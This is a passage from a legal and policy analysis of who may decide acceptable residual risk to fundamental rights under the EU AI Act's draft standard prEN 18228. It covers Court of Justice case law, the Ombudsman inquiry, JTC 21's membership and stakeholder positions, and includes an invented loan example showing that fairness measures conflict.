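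The admissions provider made several such choices before it ran any tests. It counted qualified applicants whom the software rejected, but not unqualified applicants whom it admitted. It gave every wrongful rejection the same weight, even though some applicants may have had no other university within reach. It also chose 2% as the limit. Someone who reads only that the software "met its acceptance criterion" would not know about these choices.

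A provider that avoided numbers and relied on its general impression would still be deciding whose rejections matter and how many are too many, and an authority would have less to check. Orwat and colleagues themselves write that regulation needs criteria concrete enough to prevent arbitrary assessments and give companies legal certainty. So their argument counts more against a company choosing the number by itself than against using numbers at all.

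They also point out that, even with ranking, it is difficult to turn existing laws on discrimination and data protection into general rules that a provider can apply in advance. These laws often leave room for interpretation because judges apply them afterwards, to the facts of a particular case. Court decisions may eventually help providers judge which residual risks are acceptable under Article 9. But the duties for recruitment, credit-scoring and admissions systems only begin to apply in December 2027, so the first providers will have to set their criteria without such decisions.

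## Who may decide what risk is acceptable

Under prEN 18228, each provider would decide how much residual risk it accepts. It is unsettled whether CEN and CENELEC could lawfully make that decision for all providers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards, but neither case was about a value judgement such as how much risk is acceptable.

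### What the Court of Justice has decided

*James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016) began when a builder sued Irish Asphalt over crushed rock it had supplied, which the builder had laid under the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such rock, since a private body had written it.

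The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. Its main reasons were that the standard has legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission controls the process by requesting the standard, monitoring the work and deciding on publication.

The Court also held that this presumption did not bind the Irish courts in deciding, under Irish sales law, whether the rock was of adequate quality. By analogy, a rejected job applicant who sues for discrimination might not lose just because the hiring software followed a cited standard.

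*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024) was about public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profits asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, which the standards bodies sold. The Commission refused to release them, to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On appeal, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the Court reached this conclusion because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law, and because EU institutions must be open about the law. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards.

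This right of access would be less useful under prEN 18228. A rejected applicant could learn from the standard that the provider had to set criteria, but not what they were. The criteria would be in the provider's documents, which the AI Act requires it to keep for the authorities but not to publish.

The ruling also applies only to finished standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The European Commission argues that these are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

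Neither case decided whether a private body may settle a value judgement about fundamental rights. The closest precedent is *Meroni* (9/56, 1958), in which the Court ruled that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to private bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. Setting a limit on acceptable discrimination looks more like policy. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Commission can refuse to cite them, so it is debatable whether CEN and CENELEC exercise delegated power at all.

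### The case against delegation

EU product law is meant to separate political choices from technical ones. Legislators define what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out how. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) points out that the Commission itself treats the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard as a political choice. The EU law on recreational boats, for instance, sets noise limits in decibels. Galvagna contrasts this with the draft AI Act, which required risk to be "acceptable", a word kept in the final Act, and left standards bodies and providers to work out what that meant.

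Galvagna also interviewed standards experts, mainly from JTC 21, and found that the committee tended to avoid questions of human rights law. This is a different problem from a private body making political choices. If legislators expect the standards to explain "acceptable", and the committee considers that outside its role, each company has to decide for itself what risk is acceptable.

Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards should never specify which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable. They compare setting a fairness threshold to permitting a certain level of discrimination, which they consider legally unacceptable. Like Orwat and colleagues, they treat the choice of a fairness measure as a value judgement. They add that several common measures cannot all be satisfied at once.

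An invented example shows why. A bank uses software to predict which borrowers will default, and refuses a loan to everyone the software flags. The table shows the results for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged by the software | 250 | 500 |
| Flagged borrowers who would default | 150 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

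The software's flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, which makes it fair by one measure. It also catches 75% of future defaulters in each group. But a borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused a loan in group B as in group A. Because the groups default at different rates, the bank cannot equalise all three figures unless its predictions are perfect. A standard that required flags to be right equally often in both groups would therefore favour one idea of fairness over another.

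Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard should define the possible measures and help providers disclose the results, while regulators and judges decide whether a result is acceptable. They accept that product-safety standards often set thresholds, for example for fire resistance, but consider this nearly impossible for AI because its behaviour depends so much on data and context. Their claim seems too strong for some health risks. The sterility standard for medical devices already uses a probability, and a provider can measure how often a program proposes a dangerous dose. Their argument is more convincing for fundamental rights, where people disagree about what to measure.

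Some scholars who want standards to address fundamental rights would also leave the acceptable level of infringement to the law. Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor who volunteers on the French AI standards committee, argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that standards can help providers identify the rights at stake and analyse how their systems affect them. Ho-Dac accepts that standardisation lacks democratic legitimacy but sees this as a reason to reform it, not to keep rights out. Ho-Dac writes that the law, not a standard, should set the level of acceptable infringement, and cites the AI Act's own risk categories as an example. However, those categories determine which systems are banned or high-risk, not how much risk may remain in a particular high-risk system.

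Even when legislators set the limit, a standard can affect how strict it is. EU law limits a cigarette's tar emissions to 10 milligrams, measured by ISO methods. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), which Ho-Dac discusses, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate what smokers inhale. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air during the machine test, but smokers partly cover the holes with their fingers and lips. The Court upheld the law's reference to the ISO methods, but ruled that they bind the general public only if the EU publishes them in its Official Journal.

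prEN 18228 follows part of the scholars' advice, since it sets no acceptable level of risk. But Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to make the final decision, and under the draft they may not see a provider's criteria until someone complains or an authority investigates. Keeping the decision away from a standards committee does not by itself give it to a democratic body.

### Does the Commission's review answer the objection?

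The usual reply is that public institutions remain in control, since the Commission assesses every standard before citing it, and Parliament and member states can object. But in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman quotes the Commission as denying responsibility for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with recent case law.

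In its February 2026 reply, the Commission acknowledged that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. But it maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

That position is difficult to apply to a limit on acceptable risk. If the limit is technical content, the Commission has little say in where JTC 21 sets it, but if it is a political choice, JTC 21 should not be setting it.

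Parliament and member states have less control over standards than the Commission. Gornet and Maxwell note that neither can veto a standard. They can formally object before or after citation, but the Commission decides how to respond.

These checks would still give the public some protection against a bad limit in a standard. Suppose JTC 21 allowed admissions software to wrongly reject 10% of qualified disabled applicants. The Commission would see the figure and could refuse to cite the standard. Parliament could also object to the figure, even before citation.

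prEN 18228 would not contain such a figure. One provider could set a ceiling of 2% and another 10%, both after the Commission had finished its assessment. Parliament could object to the clause that let them choose, but not to either company's choice, so the review works worst where the standard leaves the most to providers.

The Commission could still limit the damage by refusing to cite the standard until the clauses on criteria were stricter, or by insisting that the presumption of conformity cover only the process, as it largely does for medical devices. A national authority could then challenge the 10% ceiling without first overcoming a presumption in the provider's favour. But it would have to find out about the ceiling and decide for itself what was acceptable.

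### Who writes the standard

Even if the standard sets no limit, its authors decide how much freedom providers have. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. It identified 143 people involved in the committee:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
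| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's figure of a 55% business majority includes both corporations and consultancies. The group found most of the names by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, and added people whom others had described as members. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The group also could not confirm every person's membership.

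The count supports the claim that most of the people identified represented business, but not that most represented the largest technology companies. The report lists at least 15 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google, about a tenth of the total. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies.

The evidence for dominance comes mostly from interviews. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and those bodies hold the votes in JTC 21. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. Another source said about 20 people closely follow the work of one national committee, and at most five write the standards. If so, a few well-funded experts could have influence far beyond their share of the membership.

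Corporate Europe Observatory also reports a dispute over the definition of risk in international AI standards. According to an expert on both the international committee and JTC 21, that definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. The experts in JTC 21 challenged it. This suggests that industry's influence has limits, but also that the committee's membership can affect what risk providers may count as acceptable.

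### Why the two counts differ

When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about its findings, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The committee's inclusiveness task group had launched the survey in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate and said it had no official statistics of its own.

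Both counts could be accurate, because they cover different people at different times. Both may also be biased. LinkedIn searches miss experts who do not advertise their work, and a survey about diversity may attract more replies from people who care about the subject.

The business share also depends on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as business because companies may be paying them, but a self-employed consultant might choose "independent" in a survey. If seven of the 24 consultants were moved out of the business category, business would fall from 78 people to 71, just under half of 143. Nobody can tell which classification is right without knowing who the consultants' clients are.

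In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory therefore called for consultants to disclose their clients. It also wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that applying the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of their expertise. That is a good reason to let providers stay on the committee, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret.

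The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), ended the inquiry. Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. The decision was about the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether a standards body may decide what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable.

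### What the interested groups want

In *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC propose a legal ban on harmonised standards defining or interpreting Charter rights. They also want an existing Commission board to check, before the Commission proposes a law, whether the law's requirements are precise enough for standards to support. Both proposals concern standardisation in general. Applied to Article 9, the ban would probably prevent a standard from setting a limit on discrimination, and the Act itself would do badly in the check because it leaves "acceptable" so vague.

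The trade unions' position is less absolute. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights, but that leaving technical details to standards has some advantages. Giorgi wanted standards to answer practical questions, such as what a system must do to avoid discriminatory treatment and who reads the resulting reports. A standard could answer these questions without setting an acceptable level of discrimination.

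Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every step a standard requires for detecting and correcting bias without removing the harm. This objection applies to standards that regulate only the process, including ones that leave acceptability criteria to providers. It is in tension with the consumer groups' position, because a standard that guaranteed a result would have to define which results are good enough.

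The Commission says that Equinet (the network of European equality bodies) and 5Rights (a children's rights organisation) also take part in JTC 21. Their participation does not show whether they support criteria set by providers.

Industry's views on standards in general are easier to find than its views on acceptable risk. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. At least two of the committee's experts worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group, but that does not establish the group's position on Article 9.

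In the 2014 consensus paper, medical-device industry associations and notified bodies looked to harmonised standards to define when manufacturers had reduced a risk enough. AI providers may want the same certainty, especially small ones that cannot afford specialists in fundamental rights. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group drafting prEN 18228.

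Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, urges the Commission to use the delay in the standards to issue common specifications through a more open and participatory process (*European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, University of Birmingham). This would answer much of the delegation argument, since a public institution would make the choice and member states would vote on it in committee. But the Commission would still have to choose between competing measures of fairness and decide how many wrongly refused loans or university places are too many.
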